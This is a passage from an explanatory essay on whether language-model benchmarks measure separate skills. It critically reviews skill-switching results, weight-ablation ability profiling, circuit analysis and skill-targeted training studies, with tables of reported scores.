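| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 52.4% | 43.3% | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.1% | 45.6% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 12.6 |

The averages reported by He, Yang and colleagues suggest that switching is not separate from competence in each domain, although they call it an "orthogonal capability". Across the twelve models, single-skill accuracy has a correlation of 0.997 with accuracy in mixed tasks, so the first predicts the second almost perfectly. The wide range of ability among the models helps to produce such a high figure, but even among models with close scores, only Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap ranks. Predictions for a single domain are much less reliable. In mixed tasks, the accuracy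 of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 32.5% to 5.7% on planning but rose from 50.0% to 59.5% on science.

Skill entropy seems to measure something that different models share. Although the reference model was Claude Opus 4.7, eleven of the twelve models scored lower on tasks with the hardest switches than on those with the easiest, by about 5 points on average. Models most often failed by continuing with the previous step's skill and type of answer. In one example, a model that had just solved a geometry problem gave another short number when the next step required a long passage of writing. This is partly a failure to notice what kind of answer the step needs, which a score for writing or geometry alone would not show.

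### Removing the weights behind an ability

Researchers can also change the model itself. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to remove ten abilities, one at a time, from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). For each ability, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then estimated how much each weight w matters for those questions by

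importance = |∂L/∂w × w|,

where L measures the model's error. The slope ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, so multiplying it by w estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. Because the formula ignores the sign, the top of the list can also include weights whose removal should help.

They set the top 1.024% to zero, but only in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They left the attention layers, which carry information between positions, intact. Then they tested each damaged model on ten benchmarks and calculated an *Ability Impact Score*:

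AIS = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing).

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 69%, the score is 11/55, or 0.2. A score of 1 means accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing, and a negative score means it has improved.

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that their usual names are misleading. The next table uses their results for Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks whose name or purpose suggests one of the ten abilities. The rank shows how much damage removing the expected ability did, compared with removing each of the other nine.

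| Benchmark | Expected ability | AIS | Rank | Most damaging removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 6th, tied | Long-term knowledge (0.091) |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 0.026 | Last, tied | Inductive reasoning (0.064) |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | Commonsense | 0.034 | 4th, tied | Inductive reasoning (0.041) |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 5th | Commonsense and temporal reasoning (0.033) |
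| BIG-bench logical deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 2nd | Quantitative reasoning (0.069) |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 4th | Spatial reasoning (0.094) |

The average rank is 5.25, close to the 5.5 expected if ranks were drawn at random. This could mean that the benchmarks are mislabeled, as Kim and colleagues argue, but it could equally mean that the removed weights are. It is more plausible that the "commonsense" weights have little to do with common sense than that CommonsenseQA needs common sense less than almost any other benchmark on the list.

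Kim and colleagues offer two checks on the method, but neither settles this. In the first, ten volunteers with degrees read sample questions and picked the intended ability 92% of the time (74% for the ability they identified least reliably). This shows that the questions look right to people, but it doesn't show which weights a model uses to answer them. In the second, they removed attention weights as well as feed-forward weights, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77% to about 10% for both of the abilities they targeted. Removing only feed-forward weights at least avoids this general collapse. A more direct check would test whether each removal lowers accuracy on new questions about its own ability more than on questions about the other nine, and more than removing the same number of weights at random does.

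A more basic objection is that the method defines each ability by its questions. Here "spatial reasoning" means whatever helps a model answer four-option questions about objects on a small grid. All ten sets of questions are short English texts with options, so weights used for reading and for choosing an option could appear on all ten lists. There are some signs of this in *Benchmark Profiling*. On the programming benchmark MBPP, for example, all ten removals had similar effects, with scores from 0.09 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues infer that programming needs many abilities, but general damage to the model would produce the same pattern.

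*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) shows how much shared weights can matter. The study identified weights important for all three languages studied. Zeroing the top 1% of these made the models worse at predicting text by several orders of magnitude, while removing language-specific weights did more selective damage. Kim and colleagues could likewise set aside the weights that all ten lists share. They could also have another author write a second set of questions for each ability, in a different format, and check whether those questions lead to the same weights.

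Leaving attention intact also has a drawback. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged different parts of models and classified the resulting errors. Damage to feed-forward layers led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damage to attention layers led to a different pattern of errors.

If the contrast in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* also holds for reasoning tasks, an ability that relies mainly on attention will look less important than it is. Recalling details from a passage may be one such ability.

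Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. On NQ-Open, removing the weights for contextual recall lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives a score of 0.33 for that drop, but the table of scores lists 0.088. For GSM8K, the formula gives 0.049 and the table lists 0.072. The ranking of abilities within a benchmark may still be right, but comparisons between benchmarks are unreliable.

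Kim and colleagues draw two further conclusions that go beyond their evidence. They infer from a few negative scores that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance, and they describe gains of 1 to 2 percentage points on LogiQA. But the lowest score there is −0.0098, which on a four-option test means a gain of less than 1 point and could easily be chance. They also report that the three models have similar profiles, because a similarity measure with a maximum of 1 averaged 0.64 and never fell below 0.5. But unrelated profiles can score higher. Randomly shuffling ten evenly spread scores among the abilities gives an average similarity of about 0.8.

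### Following signals through the model

Kisako and colleagues avoid part of the problem with question formats by varying the format and the task separately. They tested five models of up to 8 billion weights on pairs of inputs with different right answers, such as a sentence about "keys" and the same sentence about "key". They scored every connection between each model's components by how much it contributed to the right answer. The top 2.5% formed the *circuit* for that task.

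To see whether the circuit for one task could perform another, they kept its connections as they were and replaced the signals on all the others with signals from the wrong-answer input. They measured the result by

faithfulness = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer with the circuit alone, m₁ its preference when intact, and m₀ its preference on the wrong-answer input. A value of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job.

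The circuits for calculating in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three") overlapped relatively strongly and had similar effects on other tasks. The circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating was different. Circuits for arithmetic also did poorly on grammar and word meaning, and vice versa. This is better evidence for a separate ability than *Benchmark Profiling* offers, because the circuits depended on the task rather than the wording.

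But the named parts of an ability may not match the model's own steps. Kisako and colleagues also asked models which operation comes first in expressions such as "6 + 2 * 5". Neither the circuit for this question nor the circuit for calculating the answer could fully do the other's task. A teacher would label every such calculation "order of operations", but the models may calculate without working out which operation comes first, perhaps from memory or with a collection of rules of thumb.

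Kisako and colleagues warn that a small overlap between circuits doesn't prove independence, because a few shared connections can be crucial to several tasks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that targeted damage could isolate separate language functions, but that the resulting patterns of impairment were highly entangled. The arithmetic results also cover only short expressions. On word problems, which are closer to benchmark items, the models in the circuit study were right at most 37% of the time.

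### Training on one skill

If a low ability score correctly identifies a weakness, training on that ability should help more than other training. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* with a method called STAT. GPT-4o-mini read a small model's answers to mathematics questions that were difficult for the small model, and named the skills the small model had failed to apply. The researchers then chose training questions that need those skills, or had GPT-4o-mini write new ones. The diagnosis comes from the small model's own mistakes, so it doesn't assume that every model solves an item in the same way.

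The comparison used the same number of training examples, chosen or written for their similarity to the difficult questions. The results are for Llama-3.2-3B on the MATH benchmark and averaged over nine mathematics tests.

| Training questions | MATH | Nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.0% | 30.5% |
| Original training set | 44.8% | 31.1% |
| Similar to difficult questions, chosen | 46.0% | 32.8% |
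| Similar to difficult questions, new | 48.8% | 33.0% |
| For missing skills, chosen | 51.5% | 36.5% |
| For missing skills, new | 50.2% | 37.2% |

In one example, a model handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly but failed to solve the equation that followed. Choosing by similarity led to another ellipse question, while STAT produced an equation to solve. The skill labels were therefore useful, and STAT's questions led to a MATH score 5.5 points higher than the questions chosen by similarity, a gap far too large to be explained by sampling error on 4,000 test items.

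It is less clear whether the gains stayed within the targeted skills. He, Panigrahi and colleagues show results by skill for a smaller model, but only for the ten skills it most often lacked. STAT beat the other methods on all ten, with gains of over 10 points on five of them. Without results for skills that the training did not target, we can't tell whether STAT improved specific skills or mathematics in general. Gains on other tests, such as a rise from 73% to 80% on GSM8K, don't resolve this either. The missing skills were mostly basic algebra and arithmetic, which nearly all mathematics needs, so improving only those skills would still raise many scores.

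The models also lacked mostly the same skills, so a standard course in algebra might have worked about as well as training based on each model's skill profile. Researchers could check this by training each model on the skills that another model lacks. To test for a double dissociation, they could train one copy of a model on algebra and another on geometry, then test each copy on both subjects.

He, Yang and colleagues later used STAT as a baseline in their work on switching between skills. With Qwen3-4B, STAT scored 68% on science, compared with 55% for ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without regard to skills. On planning, STAT scored 57%, compared with 67%. Targeted training therefore didn't outperform ordinary reinforcement learning in both domains, and the domains are too broad to show whether the gains came in the targeted skills.

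In a cleaner experiment, *LogicSkills* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on two formal logic skills: translating sentences into symbols, and constructing countermodels (situations in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion false). It also tested the model on a third skill, judging which conclusion follows, that was not part of the training. Accuracy on new translation items rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, and on countermodels from 0% to 23.0%. Accuracy at judging conclusions fell by 15.3 points.

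Training in translation greatly improved that skill and left the model's judgement about where it was, but a change in answer format made judgement look much worse in the three scores. After training, the model often wrote long derivations in the style of its training examples without choosing a conclusion. The share of responses with a clear choice fell from 97.3% to 61.0%. Among those responses, accuracy hardly changed, at 37.7% before training and 35.0% after.
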